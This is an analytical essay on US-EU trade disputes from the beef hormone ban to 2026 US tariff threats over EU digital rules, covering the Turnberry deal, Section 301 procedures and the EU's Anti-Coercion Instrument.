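In July 2021, the Commission also put on hold a second plan for a common levy, which was meant to help repay the EU's pandemic borrowing. US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had urged the EU to reconsider the plan, and about 130 countries had just endorsed the outline of the OECD agreement, so the EU faced American pressure and the prospect of a global deal at the same time. The levy might have failed anyway, because it would have needed unanimous approval, as the first one did.

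### Steel and aluminium

In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. They applied to the EU from 1 June and covered €6.4 billion of its exports. Three weeks later, the EU put duties on €2.8 billion of American goods, including bourbon, motorcycles, jeans and orange juice. It could move quickly because the Commission had drawn up the list in advance. The EU also argued that the American tariffs were "safeguards", a type of import protection that WTO rules allow other countries to answer without waiting for a ruling.

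Implementing Regulation 2018/886, which set these duties, also listed another €3.6 billion of goods for 2021. Committing in advance in this way makes a threat more believable.

In July 2018, Trump and Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker agreed to hold off on new tariffs while they negotiated. Trump had threatened tariffs on European cars but never imposed them during that term. The EU's retaliation may have contributed to this, but Juncker also offered to expand purchases of American soybeans and natural gas. The truce also led to the 2019 beef agreement, according to EUbusiness, so the EU made a concession in an older dispute after it had retaliated.

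The metal tariffs lasted three and a half years, until the Biden administration replaced them with quotas in January 2022 and the EU suspended its duties. The Commission had already postponed the second list, which never took effect.

### Did the ability to retaliate decide the outcomes?

| Dispute | Rule at stake | Threat or sanction | EU's ability to answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef, 1989–2019 | Ban on hormone-treated meat | 100% tariffs on $93 million of goods, later $116.8 million | Duties drafted in 1988; no right to retaliate against the 1999 tariffs | Ban kept, quota granted for other beef |
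| Aviation, 2012 | Carbon charge on intercontinental flights | Bans on airlines taking part; billions of euros of aircraft sales at risk | Could fine or ban airlines, at the risk of escalation | Charge suspended and not restored |
| Digital taxes, 2019–2021 | French tax and planned EU levy | 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of goods, never collected | Promise of a joint response, no anti-coercion law | French tax kept, EU levy shelved |
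| Steel and aluminium, 2018–2021 | None | Tariffs on €6.4 billion of exports | Retaliated against €2.8 billion of goods | No car tariffs; metal tariffs replaced by quotas |

The EU held on to its beef ban most firmly in the years when it had no legal right to retaliate. That is hard to reconcile with a general claim that EU rules survive only if the EU can retaliate. But it fits the bargaining model, in which a government keeps a rule it values highly when the tariff would do little damage.

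The WTO helped to keep that damage small, because its arbitrators allowed only about an eighth of what the Clinton administration had first threatened. But this cap doesn't fully explain why the EU kept the ban, since the EU also kept it from 1989 to 1996, when no arbitrator limited the American tariffs. In those years the United States itself chose a modest amount, close to the value of its lost beef sales. It set its tariffs over the French tax in a similar way. An American government that set tariffs without regard to the harm it claimed would be a much harder test of the EU's willingness to keep its rules.

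Public opinion is probably part of the explanation too. Consumers had distrusted hormones since a scandal over French veal in the 1970s, and the outbreak of mad cow disease made them warier. Cattle farmers also liked the ban because it kept out cheaper American beef. The airline charge had no comparable group of defenders, while Airbus and the European airlines had much to lose. Inferring how much Europeans valued each rule from whether the EU kept it would be circular, so a proper test of this explanation would need polls and lobbying records from before each threat.

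In the aviation and tax disputes, ICAO and the OECD made it easier for both sides to back down. A government can more easily suspend a rule if it can say that a global one is coming, and Washington can hold back tariffs for the same reason. ICAO's promised replacement was late and weaker, and the OECD's stalled. France still had its tax when that happened. The EU had suspended its charge on intercontinental flights, so it had to win a new political fight to restore it.

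Four well-known disputes cannot establish how often threats work. They exclude any proposals the Commission quietly dropped before a public dispute, and this omission would make the EU look firmer than it was. The result also depends on the dates chosen, since the 1987 beef threat won a delay. None of the four combined a rule the EU valued highly, a large tariff with no outside limit, and a credible European threat to retaliate. The EU carried out a threat to retaliate in only one of them, and it had no rule to give up in that dispute.

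## How did the US tie tariffs to EU digital rules in 2025 and 2026?

On 21 February 2025, a month after returning to office, President Trump signed a memorandum against what its title calls "overseas extortion" of American companies. He announced that his administration would consider tariffs in response to the digital taxes, fines and regulations that foreign governments applied to those companies. He also told USTR to decide whether to reopen its old cases against digital services taxes, including the French one. A White House fact sheet released with the memorandum named the DMA and the DSA as targets of the review, according to *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden.

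The memorandum imposed no tariffs, but it widened the 2019 dispute over digital taxes to include rules on platforms' behavior and fines for breaking them. The United States also withdrew in 2025 from the stalled OECD framework that had eased the tax dispute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026).

### The April tariffs and the Turnberry deal

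On 2 April 2025, Trump announced a 20% tariff on most EU goods. A week later he cut it to 10% for 90 days to allow talks. The White House had calculated the 20% by dividing the US goods deficit with the EU in 2024 (about $236 billion) by US imports from the EU (about $606 billion) and halving the result, so digital rules played no part in the calculation.

Trump based this tariff on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president restrict foreign commerce in a declared emergency. He interpreted the law as letting him set tariffs by executive order, without an investigation or a hearing, so he could make and change threats quickly. On 23 May he threatened the EU with a 50% tariff from 1 June, then postponed it within days. In July he threatened a 30% tariff from 1 August.

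Trump used a different law for tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which covers imports that the government considers a risk to national security. The rate on steel and aluminium reached 50% in June 2025.

Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made their deal on 27 July at Turnberry, Trump's golf resort in Scotland. The United States would charge no more than 15% on most EU goods, including cars, and that ceiling would include the normal customs duty. The EU would drop its own tariffs on American industrial goods. US tariffs on steel and aluminium stayed at 50%, though the two sides said they would consider quotas for European metal at lower rates.

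### The digital clause and its two readings

The joint statement of 21 August 2025 has one paragraph on digital trade, in which both sides promise to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU "will not adopt or maintain network usage fees", and neither side will charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. Both also support making the WTO's temporary ban on those duties permanent. The paragraph does not mention the DMA, the DSA, the AI Act or digital services taxes.

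In the Commission's view, it agreed only to the specific commitments. It regards the DMA and the DSA as legitimate laws, not "unjustified" barriers, and therefore as unaffected by the deal. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer interprets the paragraph more broadly. In December 2025 he told an audience in Washington that the deal contains "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025).

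The published statement has no clause worded that way. Greer's reading is correct only if unequal treatment of American companies counts as an unjustified barrier and the EU's laws do treat those companies unequally.

Other parts of the statement support the Commission's position. The statement names the laws on which the EU offered flexibility, such as its rules on deforestation, its carbon border levy and its laws on corporate sustainability. If the negotiators had agreed to soften the DMA, they could have named it too. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that disagreement over the digital rules was holding up the statement, which suggests that both sides left the DMA out knowingly.

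But the American reading has some basis, because the EU had little reason to sign a general promise about barriers if it had only network fees and customs duties in mind. The statement doesn't define "unjustified" or appoint anyone to decide what the word covers. It is also a political declaration rather than a binding treaty, so neither side can take the other to a tribunal over it.

### More threats after the deal

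Four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened "substantial" extra tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. He did not name the EU. Euronews (2025) called the warning particularly alarming because it came after negotiations had ended. Officials in Brussels had tolerated earlier threats because they saw them as pressure on negotiators.

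The EU had just given up network usage fees and accepted a 15% tariff. If Washington was going to make new demands within a week, also conceding on the DMA would gain the EU less than it appeared to.

On 5 September 2025, after the Commission fined Google over its advertising business, Trump wrote that he would be "forced to start a Section 301 proceeding" to cancel penalties on American companies (The Washington Times, 2025).

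On 24 November 2025, after meeting EU trade ministers in Brussels, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would settle the question of steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU found a more balanced approach to its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president in charge of competition policy, called this blackmail.

Lutnick's proposal was closer than Trump's threats to the issue linkage that Davis found effective in farm talks. European steelmakers were already paying the 50% tariff, so they had a reason to lobby for a concession on digital rules. The proposal's weakness was that the EU thought it had already negotiated these issues. The joint statement dealt with steel and digital trade in separate paragraphs and did not make one depend on the other.

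In a social media post on 16 December 2025, USTR accused the EU and some member states of a campaign of lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives against American service providers. It warned that American law allowed it to impose "fees or restrictions on foreign services" if it had to respond. It named European companies that did well in the United States, including the delivery group DHL, the software company SAP and the French AI developer Mistral. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* quoted an unnamed source who said the US government was already preparing a Section 301 investigation.

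Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič had said the day before that the EU would protect its "tech sovereignty" and that its rules were "democratically adopted", according to TMTPost's *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax*.

Although the United States sells more services to the EU than it buys, the post was a serious threat to the companies on the list. The Turnberry ceiling of 15% applies to tariffs on goods, so the United States could charge fees on European software or advertising without exceeding it.

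### The visa bans

On 23 December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. It said they had led efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions, and referred to "radical activists and weaponized NGOs". Sarah Rogers, an under secretary at the department, published the names.

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen the DSA.
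- Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.
- Clare Melford, head of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites.
- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who lead HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse.

Only Breton had held EU office, and he left in September 2024, so the bans did not hit anyone who was enforcing the DSA at the time. They may still influence people who do, because an official who expects to travel to the United States or work there later now has a personal reason to be careful. So do the outside groups, such as HateAid, that the DSA relies on to report illegal content.

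The bans also show that tariffs were one of several ways the US applied pressure, and European trade retaliation would not obviously counter the bans. They concerned speech, whereas Lutnick and Greer complained mainly about cost and market access.

### How the Supreme Court removed one tariff power

On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The ruling ended the general tariff on EU goods and took away the power Trump had used for his fastest threats. It did not affect the Section 232 tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars.

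After the court struck down the earlier tariffs, the administration moved to replace them in two steps. It first imposed a 10% tariff on imports from around the world under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary tariff of up to 15% for 150 days. That tariff ran from 24 February to 23 July 2026. Meanwhile, USTR prepared longer-lasting tariffs under Section 301. Officials said openly that they wanted to rebuild what the court had struck down, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026).

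Section 301 is slower because USTR must first publish a notice, ask the foreign government for consultations, and let companies and the public comment. It must then decide, in most cases within 12 months, whether the foreign practice meets the legal test. It can impose tariffs, suspend trade concessions or negotiate a settlement only after that decision. The law counts services and investment as commerce, so it can cover rules for search engines or app stores.

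The procedure does less to limit the size of a tariff. According to the Congressional Research Service, USTR must match its response to the damage only when action is mandatory, for instance when a country has broken a trade agreement. When USTR calls a practice "unreasonable or discriminatory", action is optional and it need not do so. USTR kept its 2020 tariffs on French goods below the revenue from the tax, but it could choose a much larger amount in a case about the DMA.

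The procedure also doesn't take very long if USTR is in a hurry. USTR opened its forced-labour investigations on 12 March 2026, reached its findings 82 days later and had tariffs in place on 24 July, after 134 days. Under this procedure, a tariff the president threatens would take about five months to impose, whereas in May 2025 he could threaten one for the following week.

The European Parliament still approved the Turnberry deal in June 2026, four months after the court had removed the legal basis for the tariff that had led the EU to negotiate. It probably did so in part because the deal also kept the tariff on European cars at 15%, and the ruling had left the US able to charge the higher Section 232 rate. European governments could also see that Section 301 tariffs were coming.

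### Forced labour, excess capacity and digital rules

By late 2026, the United States had three complaints against the EU that involved Section 301. One of them concerned digital rules, and it was the only one that had not led to a formal finding. News reports often confused the three.

| Complaint | Formal start | Position in late November 2026 | Rate for most EU goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced labour | 12 March 2026, against 60 economies | Tariffs in force since 24 July | 10%, including normal duty |
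| Excess capacity | 11 March 2026, against 16 economies | Tariffs proposed on 25 November | 15% proposed |
| Digital rules and fines | No listed investigation as of 2 November | Trump announced one on 24 July | None set |

In the forced-labour case, USTR accused 60 economies of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. It set tariffs of 12.5% for those it said had no ban and 10% for those it said had a ban but did not enforce it. The EU got the lower rate. The Commission said the EU had strict rules of its own but chose not to retaliate, on the grounds that the tariff stayed within the 15% ceiling (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *US launches trade probe into EU over big tech fines*).

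The excess-capacity case concerns factories that produce more than their markets need. On 25 November 2026, USTR (2026) found against 14 of the 16 economies, all except Norway and Mexico. For the EU, USTR complained that large-scale export financing encourages production and exports, and it proposed a 15% tariff. The Commission answered that Europe suffers from other countries' overcapacity rather than causing it.

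It also insisted that the United States could charge no more than 15% in total, "including when combined with existing duties", in a statement printed in NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026). If USTR added the new tariff to the forced-labour tariff, the total would be 25%. Covington had reported in August that USTR did not plan to exceed the rates in its trade deals.

Companies have until 5 January 2027 to comment on the proposed tariffs, according to *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (Financial News, 2026). USTR has scheduled a hearing for 25 January, so the tariffs will probably start in February or March, according to 冯's Yicai report *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (2026). Democrats in Congress have promised to fight the tariffs, and by late July opponents had begun legal challenges to the forced-labour tariffs.

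Formally, the EU cannot lower the tariffs in either case by changing the DMA, though USTR could settle the cases informally in return for digital concessions. Once the combined tariff reaches 15%, a further tariff over digital rules would exceed the Turnberry ceiling on the goods it covers. To penalize those rules, the United States would have to abandon the deal's main promise, replace one of the other tariffs, or use measures against services.

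### Threats over digital taxes

Digital taxes returned to the dispute in June 2026. Just before a G7 summit, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped its digital services tax (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税*). On 26 June he extended the threat to all imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

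The Supreme Court ruling made both threats harder to carry out, especially the second. USTR had already investigated the French tax, and in some circumstances it can reinstate tariffs from an old Section 301 case. For another country's new tax, it would normally need a new investigation. The second threat was also aimed at governments that had not yet passed anything, presumably to deter them.

The discussion continued, and in late November EU leaders were open to a digital tax despite the risk of a clash with Trump, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which relayed a Politico report.

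### Did the United States open the digital investigation?

Greer said in April 2026 that the US was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". In July, 25 members of Congress urged Trump to start trade investigations into Europe's technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). They expected the Commission to fine Google under the DMA, which it did on 23 July. Greer said the decision undermined the talks and put stable trade relations at risk.

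The next day Trump announced on social media an immediate investigation into the "robbing" of American companies. He predicted that the EU would have to reverse its fines and would face "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The Commission's chief spokesperson, Paula Pinho, welcomed the American call for dialogue and said the EU would preserve its regulatory "autonomy".

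A post by the president does not start an investigation, though many headlines treated this one as launched. USTR has to open the case, publish a notice and request consultations. In August, Covington still wrote that USTR "may initiate" the digital investigation. The Congressional Research Service's list, updated on 2 November, contains six Section 301 investigations since 2025, and none concerns the EU's digital rules. The only one that singles out an EU country is about the prices Germany pays for medicines. USTR's 25 November findings on the EU dealt with excess capacity.

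More than three months after Trump ordered a digital investigation, USTR had not formally opened it, although it had moved quickly in other cases. At the pace of the forced-labour case, an investigation opened on 24 July could have led to tariffs by early December.

USTR has not explained the delay. Its staff were busy with the other cases, which covered dozens of countries. Holding the investigation back may also have been more useful, because once USTR imposes a tariff, European exporters have already suffered the loss it had threatened. Coniglio and Ezell (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, recommended this approach a month before Trump's post. They wanted the government to threaten a Section 301 case in negotiations and bring one only as a last resort.

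That explanation fits what happened in October, when the United States repeated that it would not lower tariffs on steel and a range of other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA. The Commission passed the message to national governments, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026), a digital-rights advocate. Lutnick had made the same offer almost a year earlier, and its repetition means that the EU had not yet given Washington what it wanted.

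The United States went further with Brazil than with the EU. In July 2025, USTR opened a case over Brazil's policies on digital trade and electronic payments, along with ethanol, deforestation and other matters, and it imposed a 25% tariff a year later. It is unclear how much the digital complaints contributed. No tariff on EU goods up to November 2026 was formally based on the EU's digital rules. Instead, the United States put pressure on those rules by threatening new tariffs and refusing to lower existing ones.

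### Do the rules discriminate against American companies?

The American case against the DMA starts with which companies it covers. Five of the first six gatekeepers the Commission named in 2023 were American: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The sixth was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In 2024 the Commission added Booking, a Dutch company with an American parent. Coniglio and Ezell call the DMA a "discriminatory, extractive regulatory regime" aimed at America's biggest technology companies.

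The law does not mention nationality. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a listed type of service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Critics reply that legislators chose the thresholds and the list based on which companies they would cover. The Commission first proposed €6.5 billion and €65 billion, and raising the figures made European companies less likely to qualify. The list also omits music streaming, the business of the Swedish company Spotify.

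Andreas Schwab, the German member who steered the DMA through the European Parliament, told the Financial Times in 2021 that the law should concentrate on the largest American platforms. He opposed adding a European company "just to please Biden". His remarks provide some direct evidence of intent, and they support the American side better than the number of American gatekeepers does. But Schwab was one legislator among hundreds, and he was arguing that the law should deal with the biggest problems first.

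The EU replies that the same rules bind any company of that size. American companies dominate search, app stores and social networks, so a neutral law about dominance in those markets would mostly affect them. The DMA's list of covered services leaves out music streaming and video subscriptions, which also spares Apple Music and Netflix. Some businesses that gain from the DMA are American too, such as Epic Games, which wants to sell its games on phones without going through Apple's or Google's store. Ribera defended the Google decision as letting the best products win, whoever owns the search engine.

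Greer also complained in July 2026 that the EU's fines on Google alone came to more than 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states pay in. Trump made the same point when he said America is not Europe's "piggybank". But once a fine is final, it reduces what national governments owe to the EU budget instead of giving the Commission more to spend. That weakens the idea that the Commission fines companies to raise money, although European taxpayers benefit a little.

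The numbers alone can't settle the argument, because a fair test would compare an American company with a European one of similar size and conduct, and Europe has hardly any platforms that large. The evidence from Schwab and the higher thresholds suggests that legislators had American companies in mind and were content to leave European ones out, but it doesn't show that they would have let a European company as large as Google behave as it liked.

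USTR would not have to win this argument to impose tariffs. Section 301 also covers "unreasonable" practices, and USTR decides what that means. In its findings on excess capacity, USTR used that term without alleging discrimination.

The United States has also demanded more than equal treatment. In October 2026 it asked for softer enforcement, which would reduce Google's and Apple's costs whether or not any European company had to follow the same rules. The EU could answer a charge of discrimination by extending the DMA to more European companies, but that would not save Google or Apple anything.

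## Could the EU retaliate, and why has it held back?

On 24 July 2025, three days before the Turnberry deal, EU governments approved tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. The tariffs were due to start on 7 August, but the Commission suspended them after the deal and has never collected them. The EU has also never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI), a 2023 law that lets it restrict services and investment as well as goods.

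### The €93 billion list

The Commission compiled the list in two parts. The first responded to the American tariffs on steel and aluminium and covered about €21 billion of goods, such as soybeans, poultry and motorcycles. The second responded to the tariffs on cars and the general tariff. It covered €72 billion of goods, including aircraft worth nearly €11 billion, cars, machinery and bourbon. The highest tariff rate on the combined list is 30%.

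The EU had the votes to impose these tariffs. The Commission can impose such duties unless a qualified majority of governments votes against them, and only Hungary opposed the combined list.

The first suspension ran until February 2026, and the Commission then added six months. The Cyprus News Agency (2026) reported that the Commission extended the suspension again on 31 July 2026, a week after the American forced-labour tariffs took effect. The list remains in law, and the duties would start without another vote if the Commission let a suspension run out, but each extension makes that threat less believable.

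The list seems to have achieved little at Turnberry. Trump had threatened a 30% tariff and the EU settled for 15%, but Japan had agreed to the same rate five days earlier and South Korea did a few days later, both without preparing any retaliation. All three promised large investments or purchases in the United States. The list may have prevented something worse, but 15% looks like the rate Washington was offering big exporters anyway.

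In June 2026 the Council adopted the two regulations needed to meet the EU's tariff commitments under the deal, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026).

### How the Anti-Coercion Instrument works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), which created the ACI, defines economic coercion as a country applying or threatening measures that affect trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The European Parliament's *MEPs adopt new trade tool to defend EU from economic blackmail* explains that this needed a separate law because the WTO's dispute system cannot deal with coercion as such, only with any breach of WTO rules that comes with it.

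Lutnick's November 2025 offer to settle the metal tariffs in return for a change in the EU's digital rules appears to fit the definition closely. The general tariff of April 2025 fits less well, because Washington did not tie it to a particular European law. The Commission and the Council must also consider how severe and persistent the pressure is, whether the country applying it has a pattern of such interference, and whether that country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, such as protecting human rights.

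| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | Commission | Normally up to 4 months |
| Find that coercion exists | Council, by qualified majority | 8 weeks, normally no more than 10 |
| Hold talks and assess whether to respond | Commission | Up to 6 months, or longer if justified |
| Adopt countermeasures | Commission, with a committee of member states | No fixed limit |
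| Start the countermeasures | Commission sets the date | Normally within 3 months |

If every step under the ACI took its full normal time, the EU would need about 15 months, more than three times as long as USTR spent on its forced-labour tariffs. However, the ACI sets no minimum time for any step, so the EU could move much faster. The EU can also prepare countermeasures while another country is only threatening to act, and they then begin on the day that country carries out its threat.

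Getting enough votes may be a bigger obstacle than the deadlines. A qualified majority requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, according to the law firm Houthoff's guide *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument*. Germany and Italy together have almost a third of the population, so with a few smaller allies they could block a finding of coercion. The governments wanted this vote, and in a 2023 note the Council of the EU argued that it should take part in the finding because of its treaty powers over external action.

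A committee of member states must then approve the countermeasures by qualified majority. If it reaches no decision, the Commission cannot adopt them at that stage but may take them to an appeal committee. If that committee also reaches no decision, the Commission may adopt them. Under the regulation, the Commission should try to avoid going against the predominant view among governments, so it would probably want broad support.

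The regulation lists ten kinds of countermeasure. The EU can:

- raise tariffs, limit imports and exports, or restrict goods in transit;
- exclude foreign bidders from public contracts, or mark down their bids;
- restrict services, investment, banking and access to capital markets;
- limit the protection or commercial use of intellectual property, such as patents;
- keep chemicals, food and other regulated goods off the European market.

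A response under the ACI must be proportionate and may not exceed the injury to the EU. The EU could not, for example, answer a small tariff on French wine by shutting American cloud companies out of Europe. This makes the ACI more limited than its nickname, the "trade bazooka", suggests.

### Why digital services are hard to target

The EU sold the United States €531.6 billion of goods in 2024 and bought €333.4 billion, a surplus of €198.2 billion, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The United States could therefore tax about 1.6 times as much trade as the EU could. The €93 billion list covers a little over a quarter of the goods the EU buys from the United States.

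The EU had a services deficit of about €148 billion with the United States in 2024. Published figures vary because many articles still use the 2023 deficit of about €109 billion, and because American statistics show a considerably smaller gap. Part of the difference between EU and American statistics probably comes from Ireland, where many American companies have subsidiaries that pay their parent companies to use patents and software. Statisticians on the two sides record these payments differently.

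A large deficit seems to give the EU a lot to retaliate against, and Commission President von der Leyen suggested in April 2025 that the EU might target digital services. *EU targeting of digital services in tariff retaliation would present challenges* (2025), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, explains why this would be difficult. Platforms serve several groups of users but usually charge only one. For example, people search Google for free while advertisers pay. If the EU taxed search advertising, Google could raise its prices and pass much of the tax on to advertisers such as a hotel in Portugal, which has to advertise where potential guests are searching. Bruegel finds that small sellers already bear most of the cost of digital services taxes and pass it on to local consumers.

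To charge a tariff, officials would also need to know which services had crossed a border. An advertising sale can involve a European advertiser, a European website and several intermediaries whose computers are spread around the world. According to Bruegel, the difference between supplying a service locally and from abroad can be just an internet address, which a company can change in milliseconds.

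The ACI allows restrictions on services that a foreign-owned company supplies from inside the EU, if exempting those services would let the other country avoid the countermeasures. The regulation therefore does not support Bruegel's further argument that the ACI cannot reach platforms with substantial operations in the EU, which would exclude the biggest American platforms because they have subsidiaries in Ireland, Luxembourg or the Netherlands. The Commission would have to justify restricting these services and show that it had considered less restrictive options.

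Even if the EU can legally retaliate, it would struggle to do so without harming itself. It could bar American firms from public contracts or limit their patent rights, neither of which requires tracing individual transactions. But a hospital that lost its cloud provider would have to replace it quickly, and weaker patent protection could discourage investment in Europe. Under the regulation, the Commission should prefer measures that are effective and do little harm to EU businesses, and few measures against the large platforms would meet both criteria.

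### What would retaliation cost?

In March 2025 Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, told the European Parliament that an American tariff of 25% on European goods would reduce euro-area growth by an estimated 0.3 percentage points in the first year. If the EU raised its own tariffs in response, the loss would grow to about half a point. Retaliation would therefore add roughly 0.2 points, or about €30 billion, to the loss.

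The Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, simulated a similar trade war in February 2025. It estimated that a 25% American tariff would reduce American output by about 0.17% in the first year, and that equal European tariffs would double the loss to about 0.34%, adding about $50 billion. These figures come from different models, so the comparison is rough, but they suggest that each side could do noticeable, though limited, damage to the other.

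The existing list would do much less damage. It covers about 28% of American goods exports to the EU, at rates of up to 30%. If the damage shrank in proportion, it would cost the United States about 0.05% of its output. The Commission partly makes up for this by choosing goods from politically important places, such as soybeans and Kentucky bourbon, but an American president can reduce the political pressure by subsidising farmers.

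Neither estimate includes further American tariffs or any effect on military support, so EU leaders had to consider larger losses.

### Member states have different things to lose

Germany exported about €160 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, more than any other EU country. Ireland exported about €72 billion, largely medicines and their ingredients, but that was more than €13,000 per person, compared with about €1,900 in Germany. Ireland also hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies, so measures against either goods or services could hurt it badly.

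Governments' positions in 2025 partly reflected this exposure. Ireland and Italy urged caution, while France was the large country most willing to consider the ACI. Germany worried about its carmakers but moved closer to France's position in July, as the deadline for a 30% tariff approached.

Even France wanted its own exporters protected. In March 2025, the Commission planned to bring back its old duties from the steel dispute, including a 50% duty on American whiskey. Trump threatened a 200% tariff on European wine, champagne and spirits. France, Italy and Ireland objected, and the Commission removed bourbon, wine and dairy products from the list of tariff targets that EU governments approved in April.

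The threat worked because Europe had much more trade at risk. American distillers sold about $700 million of whiskey a year in the EU, while European producers sold about €8 billion of wine and spirits in the United States. The concession was temporary, and bourbon returned on the second list in July. But American officials had learned that a threat against one European product could change what the EU was prepared to tax.

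The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper from November 2026, finds this problem in other disputes. It counts 27 publicly documented cases of economic coercion against EU countries since 2016. At most seven countries were directly targeted or especially exposed in any one case, less than half of the 15 needed for a finding under the ACI. Twelve member states do not appear in the data. An affected government therefore has to persuade unaffected ones to risk retaliation.

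The American tariffs of 2025 were different because they hit all 27 member states. The EU still held back, so concentrated costs cannot be the whole explanation.

### Did the EU's threats work over Greenland?

On 17 January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with new tariffs unless they accepted an American purchase of Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. The tariffs would start at 10% on 1 February and rise to 25% in June. Six of the eight were EU members: Denmark, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France and the Netherlands. The other two were Norway and the United Kingdom.

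French President Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to use the ACI, and the European Parliament paused its work on the Turnberry deal. The €93 billion list was due to take effect on 7 February unless the Commission extended its suspension, so the EU could retaliate by doing nothing. On 21 January, after meeting NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte in Davos, Trump announced a "framework" for a deal on Greenland and the Arctic and dropped the tariffs. The Commission then extended the list's suspension.

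European threats may have deterred him. The timing fits, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly urged European governments not to retaliate, which suggests that Washington took the possibility seriously. But at least three other explanations also fit the evidence.

Financial markets are the strongest rival explanation for Trump's retreat. American share prices fell by about 2% on 20 January, their worst day in months, and government borrowing costs rose. In April 2025, when no European retaliation was in force, Trump had also paused most of his tariffs after bond prices fell sharply. Market losses therefore seem able to make him retreat without much pressure from the EU. However, investors were partly reacting to the prospect of a trade war, and would have worried less if they had expected Europe to give in.

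The second explanation is that Trump got something from the talks with Rutte, or could say he did. The third is opposition at home. Some Republicans in Congress objected to threatening an ally, and the Supreme Court was about to rule on the emergency law that let him impose tariffs fastest. Nobody outside the White House can say how much each of these mattered.

The episode is also a poor guide to disputes over digital rules, because no European government could bargain over Danish territory, while many would accept changes to the DMA. But the episode does show that the EU can come close to retaliating within days if it considers a demand intolerable. It had the list ready and began discussing the ACI at once, although the Commission never had to ask for a vote.

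### What China gained by retaliating

China answered the American tariffs of April 2025 with tariffs and new export controls. Exporters needed a licence to sell seven rare earth elements and the magnets that contain them. These magnets go into electric motors, missiles and many car parts, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. Within weeks some carmakers were running short of them, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for several days.

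In May the United States cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China cut its own from 125% to 10%. The magnets were one reason. Another was that the 145% tariff had stopped much of the trade, and American retailers were warning about empty shelves.

The second round gives clearer evidence. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, which affected many Chinese firms. In October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Under a deal reached on 30 October, China suspended its new controls for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for the same period and cut one of its tariffs from 20% to 10%.

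China had thus used retaliation to make the United States suspend a technology rule, which is close to what the United States wants from the EU. But American tariffs on Chinese goods remained higher than those on European goods, and each side only suspended its measures.

The EU supplies no input that would stop American factories so quickly. The closest is the equipment for printing the most advanced computer chips, which only the Dutch company ASML can supply. But chipmakers could keep using the machines they already own for some time, and ASML depends on American components. Europe also sells the United States many medicines, but withholding them would endanger patients. When the Commission consulted companies in May 2025 about limiting exports, it proposed restrictions on steel scrap and chemicals worth only €4.4 billion.

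China's government can also impose export licences on its own, while the EU can restrict exports under the ACI only after the votes described above.

China's controls have also pushed the EU to look for new suppliers of critical minerals, and on 9 December 2026 the Commission announced a plan to find them. It wants no outside country to supply more than 65% of the EU's needs for any strategic raw material, according to ABC News' *EU rolls out economic defenses aimed at China in all but name* (2026).

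### Too little will or too few tools?

Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that the EU already has a powerful tool against coercion, the Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI), but that governments may not agree to use it. They support new laws for other problems, such as dependence on a single supplier of medicines. Schaupp's paper for the Global Trade Policy Observatory adds that the ACI's design makes hesitation worse. Governments must vote by qualified majority to recognise coercion, even though this step imposes no penalty on the other country. Those that fear eventual retaliation can therefore stop the process before anyone has proposed countermeasures.

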